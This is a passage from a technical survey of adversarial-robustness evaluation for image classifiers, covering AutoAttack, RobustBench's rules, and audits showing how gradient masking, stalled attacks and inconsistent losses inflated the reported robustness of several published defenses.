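AutoAttack uses a targeted form of DLR, which aims at one wrong class $t$ at a time:

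$$\text{DLR}_t=\frac{z_t-z_y}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac12\big(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\big)}$$

The fourth logit keeps the loss from getting stuck at −1 when the target is the third-ranked class. The attack tries each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits as the target, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10. The targeted form beat the untargeted form in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and ImageNet, once by more than 12 points.

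### Four attacks that fail on different models

FAB, the third attack, looks for the smallest change that produces a mistake, whereas PGD looks for the worst mistake within a fixed limit. At each step, FAB treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat and uses this approximation to move to a nearby point on the boundary. It uses gradients of the logits rather than of the loss, and it often works on models that mask the loss gradient.

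Square Attack is a black-box attack that uses the model's output scores but not its gradients. It changes randomly placed squares in the image and keeps a change if it brings the image closer to being misclassified. Misleading gradients have no effect on it, so it is a useful check on AutoAttack's other attacks, which rely on gradients.

The table gives the fixed settings and the results on 49 models without random components. "Improved on the published figure" counts the models on which an attack, used alone, gave a lower accuracy than the defense's paper reported. The last column gives the largest number of points by which the attack trailed the best of the four attacks on any one model.

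| Attack | Setting | Improved on the published figure | Worst failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 100 steps | 21 of 49 | 89 points |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | 100 steps for each of 9 classes | 45 of 49 | Under 12 points |
| Targeted FAB | 100 steps for each of 9 classes | 39 of 49 | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | 17 of 49 | 89 points |

Croce and Hein report 70 points as Square Attack's worst failure in their main text, but their appendix contains a larger one. An ensemble-diversity model had 88.55% accuracy under Square Attack but only 0.01% under the DLR attack.

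The DLR attack is the most dependable of the four and the best choice for someone who can run only one. The others are still worth running because they fail on different defenses. Cross-entropy Auto-PGD had its worst result on the defense called rethinking cross-entropy, where it left accuracy at 89.5% while the DLR attack reduced it to zero. FAB did not fool k-Winners Take All on any image, but Square Attack reduced the same model's accuracy to 20.4%, lower than any of the gradient-based attacks did. Square Attack was also the strongest of the four on nearly all the models that classify handwritten digits.

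AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds, as in Goodfellow's attack bundling. This helps because even attacks with similar scores may succeed on different images. On a model trained with bilateral adversarial training, the two strongest attacks individually reduced accuracy to 29.7% and 29.1%, and all four together reduced it to 26.9%.

### What AutoAttack found

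Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on over 50 models from 35 papers, mostly from leading machine learning and computer vision conferences. They used the original models where they could get them and retrained the rest with the authors' code. The sample leaves out defenses whose authors shared neither models nor code, either because they did not reply or because they could not provide them.

Of the 49 models without random components, 48 scored below their published figure. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. Several defenses with published claims of record robustness were less robust than the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. Some published figures came from only part of the test set, which could account for small differences but not for a drop of 30 points.

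The one exception was a defense published in 2019 by Qin and colleagues, who had reported 52.81%, while AutoAttack gave 52.84%. They had tested it with 180 restarts of a PGD variant at 200 iterations each, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack. So defense authors could get an accurate figure on their own.

Another model provides a rare check on AutoAttack itself. Its developers trained it on handwritten digits in a way that allows mathematical proofs of robustness, and they proved that its robust accuracy was at least 93.32%. AutoAttack measured 93.96%, which is therefore at most 0.64 points above the true value. The developers had published a figure of 96.38% from their own attack.

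For defenses that use randomness, Croce and Hein changed Auto-PGD to average 20 gradients at each step, as in EOT, and Square Attack to average the model's scores over 20 runs. They left out FAB because it stops at or very near the boundary between two classes, where a new random draw can easily restore the right answer. Cross-entropy did slightly better than DLR against these defenses. It keeps lowering the model's confidence in the correct class after the first mistake, which makes the mistake more likely to recur on the next draw.

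The AutoAttack evaluation included six randomized models, three of them under two perturbation limits. Accuracy was lower than previously reported in all nine settings, and by more than 10 points in seven. For six of the nine, the earlier figures are extrapolated from the original paper's tables, so the exact drops are less certain.

Four of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke by hand also appear in this study, but the comparison is rough because some versions and perturbation limits differ. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of rethinking cross-entropy and ensemble diversity to 0%, about as low as the hand-built attacks did. ME-Net kept 18% accuracy under AutoAttack and 15% under the hand-built attack. With adversarial training added, it kept 26% under AutoAttack and 32% under the hand-built attack, so AutoAttack was stronger there. The hand-built attack was much stronger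 only against k-Winners Take All, where it reduced accuracy to 0.16%, while AutoAttack left 18.5%.

AutoAttack alone would have lowered the published robust accuracy of each of these four defenses by more than 20 points. This supports the reviewer's suspicion that breaking many of the thirteen defenses had not required a careful adaptive attack. It is weaker evidence about the detectors among the thirteen, since none of the four is a detector.

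### RobustBench and its rules

Earlier attempts to standardize how defenses are tested had struggled. Two competitions in 2017 and 2018 had deadlines and captured only the defenses that existed at the time, and the RobustML website relied on outside researchers to submit evaluations, which they seldom did. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) therefore introduced a public leaderboard that gives every entry the same baseline evaluation with AutoAttack. The leaderboard grew to more than 120 evaluations, with over 80 of the models available to download.

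Each ranking has a fixed threat model. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the limits are 8/255 in ℓ∞ distance and 0.5 in ℓ2 distance. On ImageNet, the ℓ∞ limit is 4/255, and the evaluation uses a fixed random sample of 5,000 images. To enter, researchers must have a publicly available paper and share the trained model with the organizers, who run AutoAttack themselves. The organizers may temporarily list the researchers' own result, but they mark it as unverified and can remove it if the researchers never share the model.

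The most important rules concern the kinds of model that can enter. RobustBench excludes three:

| Excluded | Examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose gradients are generally zero | Thermometer encoding | Gradient attacks fail, and someone would have to fit BPDA to each defense |
| Models that make random choices while classifying | ME-Net, mixup inference | EOT does not always suffice, and answers can change between runs, so robust accuracy needs a different definition |
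| Models that run an optimization loop while classifying | Defense-GAN, generative classifiers | Computing gradients through the loop is very difficult or very expensive |

Croce and colleagues argue that these features usually make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. No standard test works reliably across such defenses, so each needs its own attack. The researchers chose a reliable ranking over one open to everyone, but promised to relax the rules if a dependable test for the excluded models appears.

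I think this is a serious drawback of automation, because the excluded features are common among the defenses that audits have broken.

These rules exclude three of the thirteen defenses in the hand-built audits (ME-Net, mixup inference and generative classifiers), so a leaderboard like this could neither rank them nor reveal their weaknesses. Croce and colleagues concede that the rules may bias the leaderboard and discourage research on the excluded approaches.

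If another attack lowers a listed model's accuracy below AutoAttack's figure within the same limits, the leaderboard also shows the lower figure, in a column for the best known robust accuracy. One early leader had 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% under a stronger combination of attacks that its developers had run. In late 2020, the leaderboard's website, *RobustBench: A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, was already replacing AutoAttack's figure with the lower one. Croce and colleagues also promise to replace AutoAttack if another attack that needs no tuning consistently beats it on many models with a similar amount of computation.

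AutoAttack now includes an automatic warning for cases where it may be too weak. Square Attack runs last, on the images that survive the three gradient-based attacks, so it should find little that they missed. If it lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points, the software warns that the result may be unreliable and that the model may need an adaptive attack. The idea came from k-Winners Take All, a defense whose accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4% when Square Attack was run with 30 restarts instead of one.

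AutoAttack takes little of a researcher's time but a lot of computing. On a single graphics processor, evaluating one robust CIFAR-10 model took 11.8 hours and evaluating another took 15.1. Weak models take less time because AutoAttack stops working on an image as soon as one attack succeeds on it. The random starting points barely affect the results. Over four repetitions with different starts, the standard deviation was below 0.02 points for each of four models.

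### Criticisms and use in 2026

Croce and Hein never presented AutoAttack as the strongest possible attack. They recommend it as a "minimal test" for any new defense.

Defense authors can adapt to a fixed public test without making their models more robust, as Tramèr and colleagues had warned of any standard attack. Croce and colleagues acknowledge this danger and ask for adaptive attacks from outside researchers as a safeguard. However, this relies on volunteers, and a shortage of them had held back RobustML.

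Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues have become slightly more cautious in their claims for the fixed test. In late 2020, they wrote on RobustBench's website that, with its restrictions on models, robustness could be estimated accurately without adaptive attacks. In the *RobustBench* software documentation as of May 2026, they say "mostly without adaptive attacks" and describe the fixed test and adaptive attacks as complementary.

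Another criticism is that experts chose the four attacks by hand, and there is no reason to think they found the best combination. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, used a program to choose the attacks. The program starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly adds the attack, and the number of iterations, that break the most additional images per iteration. They built one ensemble for ℓ∞ and one for ℓ2, each on a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, and ran them unchanged on 45 leading RobustBench models. The ensembles lowered the best known robust accuracy for 29 of these models. This shows that AutoAttack can overestimate robustness even for models that satisfy all of RobustBench's rules, although the count does not show by how much.

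*VanillaBench* (2026) objects that the RobustBench leaderboard lacks ordinary models for comparison, which hides how much clean accuracy models lose when they are made robust. The CIFAR-10 list does include one ordinarily trained model, with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, but a single reference model helps little in judging dozens of different architectures. Croce and colleagues themselves warn that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use, where attackers may not keep to small ℓ∞ or ℓ2 changes.

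Despite this, AutoAttack was still RobustBench's default in May 2026, and *VanillaBench* calls RobustBench the most widely used standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness. Researchers also use AutoAttack on models that the leaderboard would reject. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) built a classifier from artificial oscillators that start in random states, and trained it without adversarial examples. The classifier kept 76.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual limit of 8/255 under the version of AutoAttack for randomized models, with 20 gradients averaged at each step.

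That is higher than the 73.7% of the best CIFAR-10 model in RobustBench's May 2026 collection, but the two figures come from different procedures, and Habibi and colleagues cite leaderboard results only as context. They also ran black-box attacks, transferred examples from another model, and varied the number of PGD steps to look for gradient masking. These are sensible precautions, but Habibi and colleagues were testing their own defense, and RobustBench's organizers do not trust a standard attack to be enough for randomized models like theirs.

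## Attacks that stall before finding an adversarial example

AutoAttack's fixed settings guard against a common error in defense papers, which is stopping the attack before it finds an adversarial example that exists. Even when an input that maximizes the loss would fool the model, PGD climbs towards that maximum in small steps and can fail on the way. The loss surface may be so jagged that the slope at one point doesn't predict the slope at the next, rounding errors may reduce the slope to zero, or the attack may take too few steps.

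### A jagged loss surface: k-Winners Take All

Most defenses that mask gradients do so by accident, but Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) did it deliberately in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*. They doubted that anyone could eliminate adversarial examples while keeping accuracy high, so they tried to make the examples hard to find.

An ordinary network passes each layer's outputs through an activation function, usually ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Xiao and colleagues replaced it with a function that keeps only the $k$ largest values in the layer:

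$$\phi_k(\mathbf y)_j=\begin{cases}y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest values of } \mathbf y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In their most robust version, $k$ is 10% of the layer's width.

Suppose a layer has the outputs (5.00, 3.01, 3.00, 1.00) and $k$ is 2, so only the two largest values pass to the next layer. A neuron there weights the second output by 2, the third by −2 and the others by 0, so its input is 6.02. If a tiny change to the image turns the outputs into (5.00, 3.00, 3.01, 1.00), the third value passes instead of the second, and the neuron's input becomes −6.02. With ReLU, all four values would pass, and the input would change only from 0.02 to −0.02.

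A switch in an early layer can cause more switches in later layers. Xiao and colleagues also proved that the wider a layer is, the smaller the change needed to cause a switch.

Between two switches the network is a linear function, so its gradient there is correct but useless beyond the next switch. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit as they moved an image in a random direction. The gap stayed nearly constant, jumped, and stayed nearly constant again within a change of 0.1% to the input. A typical PGD step is much longer than these flat stretches, so it lands where the gradient no longer applies.

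Xiao and colleagues published similar plots to explain why their defense works. They also argued that BPDA would fail, because the attacker would need a smooth stand-in for every layer and the errors would accumulate.

They did check for masking by testing whether black-box attacks worked better than white-box ones. Their ordinarily trained network kept 62.6% accuracy on adversarial examples transferred from a different network, and only 13.1% under the strongest white-box attack. But transfer is a weak test. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of under 50% accuracy. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) also points out that the transfer attack was not adaptive and that the tests left out an attacker who can query the defended model.

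The auditors first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of 40. The loss swung up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then replaced the gradient at the current image with an average over $M=20{,}000$ randomly perturbed copies of it:

$$g(x)\propto\sum_{j=1}^{M/2}\Big[\nabla_x L(f(x+\delta_j),y)+\nabla_x L(f(x-\delta_j),y)\Big],\qquad \delta_j\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

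The noise level $\sigma$ is 8/255, the same as the perturbation limit, so the copies cover a region far larger than one plateau. Individual gradients point in different directions, but their average keeps any trend they share, which the attack can follow. A hundred steps require two million gradients per image. The attack reduced the defense's accuracy from 13.1% to 0%, and the adversarially trained version's from 50.0% to 0.16%.

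The second result is more damaging. In Xiao and colleagues' own tests, the same network with ReLU and adversarial training kept 43.6% accuracy under attack. PGD could not find difficult examples for the defended network during training, so the network learned to resist only weak attacks. If it had been robust, averaging the gradients would have helped the attacker little.

### Numerical instability: error-correcting codes

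Ordinary rounding can also remove a gradient. *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness* (Verma and Swami) gives each class a code word of zeros and ones and trains a separate classifier to predict each bit. The ensemble chooses the class whose code word is closest to the predicted bits. If every pair of code words differs in at least eight bits, the ensemble can tolerate three wrong bits, so an attacker has to fool at least four classifiers with the same perturbation.

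Each classifier's raw output $z$ passes through a sigmoid, $s=1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The published code then took a logarithm and applied the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities. The cross-entropy loss used in the attack took another logarithm. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to computing $\log(\exp(y))$, which is mathematically equal to $y$ but can make the computed gradient useless.

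For example, if a classifier's raw output is 20, its sigmoid $s$ is about 0.999999998, which the usual 32-bit number format rounds to exactly 1. The computer therefore calculates the sigmoid's slope, $s(1-s)$, as 0 instead of about $2\times10^{-9}$. PGD gets no direction from that classifier, as with the rescaled logits that defeat cross-entropy.

The auditors removed the sigmoid and the logarithm that followed it, and attacked the raw outputs with the Carlini-Wagner loss. Accuracy fell from the reported 57% to below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with five random starts per class, and counted an attack as successful if the model misclassified the image at any intermediate step. This reduced accuracy to below 5%.

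Verma and Swami's own results already contained a sign of the problem. Their defense kept nearly 40% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey. A classifier can't get more than about 10% right on ten equally common classes if all the images are identical. Verma and Swami had called their plot of accuracy against perturbation limit "crucial evidence" of genuine robustness, because accuracy dropped steeply as the limit grew.

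A later version of the idea was more robust. In the original ensemble, groups of four classifiers shared most of their layers, so a perturbation that fooled one was likely to affect the others. Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, built ensembles of 16 classifiers with different amounts of sharing and attacked them with the techniques from the audit. The table gives the lowest accuracy on CIFAR-10 under any of their ℓ∞ attacks with a perturbation limit of 0.031.

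| Ensemble | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 16 ordinary networks that vote | 0.0% |
| Code ensemble, layers shared in groups of four | 1.4% |
| Code ensemble, layers shared in pairs | 7.1% |
| Code ensemble, nothing shared | 26.4% |

Unstable arithmetic probably does not explain the fully independent ensemble's 26.4% accuracy under PGD. When Philippon and Gagné removed the squashing function before attacking, the ensemble scored 27.7%, so the function had not been protecting it. The 26.4% is still an upper bound on robust accuracy, measured by the defense's own developers. It also depended heavily on which perturbed image they kept. The same PGD attack left accuracy at 41.1% when they used only its final image, and at 26.4% when they used the last image that had fooled the model.

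### Too little search: ensemble diversity

A defense can also look robust without interfering with gradients at all. Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, trained three networks to agree on the correct class but disagree about the wrong ones. Their training loss was

$$\sum_{m=1}^{3}\text{CE}(f_m(x),y)\;-\;\alpha\,H(\bar f(x))\;-\;\beta\,\log V^2$$

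Here $\bar f$ is the average of the three networks' predictions, and $H$ is its entropy, which grows as the probabilities spread more evenly over the classes. $V$ is the volume spanned by the networks' predictions for the wrong classes, rescaled to equal length. It is largest when no two networks assign probability to the same wrong class. In the ideal case on CIFAR-10, the networks split the nine wrong classes, three each. A perturbation that pushes one network towards "cat" should then have little effect on the other two.

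Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in this loss that would mask gradients, so they suspected the attack. Pang and colleagues had run PGD for ten steps, each a tenth of the perturbation limit. At a limit of 0.01, the permitted range for each value is 0.02 wide, and ten steps of 0.001 cover only half of it. An attack that starts at a random point near one end of the range can't reach the other.

This may explain the auditors' odd finding that the basic iterative method, which is PGD started from the unmodified image, reduced accuracy to 46.6%, while PGD reduced it only to 48.4%. The unmodified image is in the middle of the allowed range, so ten steps are just enough to reach either end. Pang and colleagues also ran a version with momentum, but the three attacks are so similar that when one stalls, the others usually do too.

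The auditors started from the published code and model, and changed the attack one setting at a time:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original PGD, 10 steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as long | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three runs per image | 7% |
| Brendel and Bethge's attack added | 5% |
| The same attack, repeated a few times on the remaining images | 0% |

The step size alone accounts for 22 of the 48 points. Running PGD for more than 250 steps made no difference, which would normally suggest that the attack had converged. Accuracy under the attack was still 10% at that point, although the model's robust accuracy is zero.

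Brendel and Bethge's attack got past this point because it starts from a heavily perturbed image that the model already misclassifies, then moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original. The auditors made the starting images with PGD at a perturbation limit of 0.15, fifteen times the limit they were testing.

Genuine robustness would have shown up as a floor that survived these changes, as it did for asymmetrical adversarial training.

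### Masking in a 2024 defense: Ensemble everything everywhere

Papers with these problems kept appearing after the 2020 audit. In *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defense that needs no adversarial training. It feeds a single network a stack of noisy copies of the image at different resolutions. It also trains a small classifier on each of several intermediate layers and combines the classifiers' outputs with a rule called CrossMax.

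CrossMax starts from a table with one row of class scores per layer. It subtracts each row's largest score from that row, so that no layer can dominate by being more confident than the rest. It then subtracts each column's largest score from that column and returns the third-highest remaining score for each class. An attacker who pushes only one or two layers to an extreme should therefore have little influence on the answer.

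*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the defense's reported robust accuracy as 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had also started from a plain grey image and used gradient descent to push the model towards a class, and the resulting image resembled that class to a human eye. Robust models often have this property, so it suggested that the gradients were useful.

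Zhang and colleagues found severe gradient masking. They plotted the loss around an image, and the surface was covered in spikes. Most of the spikes disappeared when they held the random noise constant, but there was still a local minimum that could trap an attack. The original attack also found adversarial examples for only 60% of the images in a test where the evaluators had ensured that every image had one.

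They trained the defense with its public code, and built up their attack in stages. These are the resulting accuracies at a limit of 8/255:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy without CrossMax, transferred to the defense | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
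| The same, with more steps, more draws and the Carlini-Wagner loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with an adapted Auto-PGD attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The figures come from 100 test images, averaged over ten runs, so differences of a point or two mean little.

The transferred attack is the clearest evidence of masking. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average, attacked the altered model, and tried the resulting images on the real defense. These images worked better than a direct attack on the defense. If a model is robust, a direct attack should work at least as well as a transferred one, as it did for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

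The audit's first version also had an error. It reported near-zero accuracy, but Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the attack had broken the perturbation limit. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured its limit of 8/255 from the previous round's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could grow to 160/255. When Fort reran the code, the change reached 15.8/255 after two rounds and about 30.5/255 after four.

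The auditors acknowledged the bug, and the table above comes from their corrected version. For that version, they saved the finished images and tested them with a separate program, a check that would have caught the bug.

Fort maintains that the defense has meaningful robustness. He measured a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 under attacks that stayed within the limit. This doesn't contradict the 13.6%, because he used a stronger model built on all 54 layers of the network. His figure is still less than half of the 48% originally claimed.

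He also argues that some successful attacks change what people see. When he showed a lecture audience two attacked images and a short list of classes, they mostly agreed with the model's wrong answers, such as "road" for a picture of a house. If this is common, some of the model's apparent mistakes are reasonable. But two images and a restricted choice of answers are weak evidence, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their own perturbations were interpretable.

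### Masking by chance: TRADES

Masking can even appear in adversarial training, the approach that had held up best in audits. TRADES, a widely used variant from 2019, trains a model to minimize

$$\text{CE}(f(x),y)+\beta\,\max_{\delta}\,\text{KL}\big(f(x),f(x+\delta)\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how much the model's predictions for the clean and perturbed images differ. The training attack perturbs the image to increase this difference rather than to move the prediction away from the correct label. A larger $\beta$ gives robustness more weight relative to clean accuracy.

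Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained the same network on CIFAR-100 several times, changing only the random seed. Two of the runs gave these results:

| Run | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack | Square Attack alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 24.4% | 20.3% | 24.3% |
| Unstable | 28.7% | 10.4% | 12.2% |

The unstable model looks better under PGD but is about half as robust under AutoAttack. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, breaks far more images than PGD, so the gradients must be misleading. Researchers often save whichever version of a model scores best against PGD during training, which can favour models with masked gradients.

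Li and colleagues called a run unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. They counted such runs for several settings, with ten runs each:

| $\beta$ | 128 images per batch | 256 images | 512 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A lower learning rate also helped. With $\beta=3$ and batches of 128 images, all ten runs were unstable at a rate of 0.1 and none at 0.01. The problem was much rarer on CIFAR-10, where one of 18 runs was unstable. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) reports that standard TRADES models do not mask gradients and that PGD and AutoAttack give equivalent results on them. Both findings can be right because masking depends strongly on the settings and the seed.

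The cause seems to be how the training attack and the model compete. In some unstable periods, the perturbations helped the model, which classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the model had overfitted to the training attack and reached a region where most gradient attacks have little effect on its predictions.

Some runs recovered on their own after an unusually large training update, and Li and colleagues imitated this. After each pass through the training data, they estimated how much PGD could still raise the loss, which should be close to zero if the attack has converged. If the estimate was too high, they added random noise to the first ten batches of the next pass. With the same seeds that had produced unstable models, average accuracy under PGD fell from 27.6% to 24.5%, while accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.9% to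 20.0%.

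## Attacks that optimize the wrong objective

An attack that maximizes the wrong quantity can fail even if it finds the maximum, because the model may still classify the input with the highest loss correctly. More steps or smoother gradients can help an attack that stalls before it reaches an adversarial example, but they don't correct the objective.

Such a loss is inconsistent. Suppose a model gives an image scores of 5 for dog, 2 for cat and 1 for frog, and answers with the highest-scoring class. The correct answer is dog, so an attacker tries to maximize the highest score among the wrong classes. A perturbation that adds 10 to every score raises this loss from 2 to 12, but the model still answers "dog". A better loss is the cat score minus the dog score, which stays at −3 under this perturbation and becomes positive only when the cat score exceeds the dog score.

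Even cross-entropy is not strictly consistent. If a model gives a picture of a dog a 45% probability of being a dog and 50% of being a cat, it misclassifies the image, and the loss is −ln 0.45, or about 0.80. If it gives dog 40% and two other classes 30% each, it classifies the image correctly, but the loss is higher, about 0.92. This rarely matters with an ordinary classifier, since a strong attack usually pushes the correct class's probability much lower than that. An inconsistent loss can also succeed against a weak defense, as the averaged probabilities did against EMPIR. The risk is greater when a detector or some other step follows the classifier, because the attacker then has to do more than change the classifier's answer.

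### Asymmetrical adversarial training

Yin, Kolouri and Rohde used the loss in the dog example to test their own defense, asymmetrical adversarial training, which trains a separate detector for each class. The dog detector learns to give high scores to clean images of dogs and low scores to everything else, including images that an attacker has perturbed to make the network classify them as dogs.

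Yin and colleagues proposed two ways of using the detectors. In the first, an ordinary classifier picks a class, and the defense rejects the image if that class's detector gives it too low a score. In the second, the defense uses no separate classifier. It picks the class whose detector gives the highest score and rejects the image if that score is too low.

Tramèr and colleagues initially expected the defense by Yin and colleagues to withstand their attacks. They write that Yin and colleagues seemed to have done everything right. Yin and colleagues had attacked the detectors separately, then attacked the full defense with a loss designed for it. They had also shown that increasing a detector's score without limiting the perturbation produced recognizable images of the detector's class, as happens with other robust models.

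The problem was the loss. Let $z_i$ be the classifier's logit for class $i$, $h_i$ the score from that class's detector, and $f(x')$ the classifier's answer. Against the version with a separate classifier, the original attack maximized

$$L(x',y)=\begin{cases}\max_{i\neq y}z_i(x')-z_y(x') & \text{if } f(x')=y\\[2pt] \max_{i\neq y}h_i(x') & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The first line pushes the classifier towards any wrong answer, which is a sound objective. Once the answer is wrong, the second line increases the highest score among the wrong classes' detectors, which may not be the score for the class the classifier outputs. If the classifier now outputs "cat" but the frog detector has the highest score, the attack keeps raising the frog score. Whether the defense accepts the image depends only on the cat detector, so the attack can use up its permitted changes without getting any closer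 to success.

An obvious repair is to raise the score of whichever detector matches the classifier's current answer. Tramèr and colleagues considered this and decided against it, because if the answer later switches from cat to frog, the work on the cat detector is wasted. They chose a target class $t$ in advance instead:

$$G_t(x')=s_t(x')-\max_{i\neq t}s_i(x'),\qquad L(x',t)=\begin{cases}G_t(x') & \text{if } G_t(x')<\kappa\\ h_t(x') & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

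Here $s$ stands for the scores that determine the answer, which are the classifier's logits $z$ in the first version of the defense and the detector scores $h$ in the second. The attack first changes the model's answer to $t$, then raises the score of $t$'s detector until the defense accepts the image. The small constant $\kappa$ keeps the target's score slightly ahead so that the answer does not immediately flip back. A larger lead would not help, because the defense does not use the classifier's confidence.

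The auditors ran 100 PGD steps for each of the nine wrong classes and kept the best result. With the detector thresholds set to reject 5% of clean images, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11% for the version with a separate classifier, and from 55% to 37% for the version with detectors alone. Ordinary adversarial training achieves more than 37%.

Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the training had a similar gap. The cat and frog detectors learn to give a perturbed image of a dog a low score, but the dog detector never learns to give it a high one. They think training every detector on the perturbed images might produce a more robust defense.

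### Why attacking each class in turn helps

A multi-targeted attack aims at each wrong class separately. On CIFAR-10 this takes about nine times as much computation as a single attack, but the loss is often easier to write. For example, if a defense has a separate detector for each class, an attack targeting "cat" always has the same two goals, which are to make the model output "cat" and to make the cat detector accept the input. An untargeted attack has to fool the detector for whichever wrong class the model currently outputs, so its second goal changes whenever the output changes.

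A multi-targeted attack also searches more widely than an untargeted one because it targets each wrong class separately. An untargeted attack tends to move towards whichever wrong class is closest at the start, even if the defense would reject the image there and accept it as some other class.

The same approach broke the defense called rethinking cross-entropy, from Pang and colleagues, who had also proposed the ensemble-diversity defense. They assigned every class a fixed point $\mu_i$ in the network's feature space, and trained the network $g$ to place each image near the point for its class. This replaces cross-entropy during training with what they call the Max-Mahalanobis center loss:

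$$L_{\text{MMC}}(g(x),y)=\tfrac12\,\|g(x)-\mu_y\|_2$$

The model classifies an image by picking the nearest of the fixed points. But Pang and colleagues tested it with ordinary attacks on cross-entropy, treating the negative distances as logits. The largest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200, so the probabilities of the wrong classes were practically zero.

The auditors first divided the logits by a large constant, which had broken an older defense with similarly extreme logits. Accuracy fell only from 24% to 18%. They then stopped using the probabilities and instead moved the image's features towards the point for each wrong class $t$ in turn, by minimizing $\|g(x')-\mu_t\|_2^2$. This reduced accuracy to below 0.5%.

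Tramèr and colleagues do not count this among the inconsistent losses. Vanishing gradients were probably the original attack's main difficulty, and AutoAttack's DLR loss also avoids them. In both cases, though, the auditors found a better loss by starting from the rule the defense uses to reach its final answer.

### The Odds are Odd

It is especially easy to choose a bad objective when attacking a detector, because a standard attack can fool the classifier every time and still leave signs that the detector can find. The Odds are Odd, by Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, bases its detector on the idea that random noise changes a model's output more for an adversarial image than for a clean one.

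Let $y$ now be the class the model predicts, which for a successful adversarial image is a wrong class, and let $i$ be any other class. The detector compares the logits of the image with those of many noisy copies $x+\delta$, and computes

$$\bar\Delta_{y,i}(x)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[z_i(x+\delta)-z_y(x+\delta)\big]}_{s_1}+\underbrace{z_y(x)-z_i(x)}_{s_2}$$

For each class $i$, the defense adds two terms. The confidence term, $s_2$, is the predicted class's lead over class $i$ on the image itself. The noise term, $s_1$, is the negative of that lead on noisy copies of the image. Their sum is how much the lead shrinks when noise is added. The defense rejects the image if this sum exceeds a threshold for any class $i$.

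These hypothetical numbers show how two common kinds of attack get caught, if the threshold is 3:

| Image | Lead without noise ($s_2$) | Average lead with noise ($-s_1$) | Lead lost ($s_1+s_2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Adversarial, from PGD | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Adversarial, from a minimum-distance attack | 0.1 | −5 | 5.1 |

PGD keeps increasing the model's confidence in the wrong class after the first mistake because its loss rewards this. The wrong class ends up with an abnormally large lead, much of which noise removes. A minimum-distance attack, such as FAB, stops just across the decision boundary. The wrong class's lead there is tiny, but a little noise restores the original class.

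Roth and colleagues also combined PGD with EOT, averaging over the noise so that the input would still be misclassified when noise was added. This lowers the noise term, but PGD can still produce an abnormally high confidence term. The attack's success rate stayed low, even though EOT was the right way to handle the randomness.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that a successful adversarial image needs about the same confidence and the same resistance to noise as an ordinary clean image. So they gave the attack an ordinary clean image to imitate. They picked a clean image $x_t$ from another class and used PGD to minimize

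$$\|z(x')-z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

Logit matching perturbs an image so that its logits match those of a target image $x_t$. If the original is a dog and $x_t$ is a typical cat, a successful attack makes the model classify the perturbed dog as a cat with the confidence it would have for a real cat, so the confidence term looks normal. Unlike cross-entropy, this loss penalizes an attack for making the model too confident.

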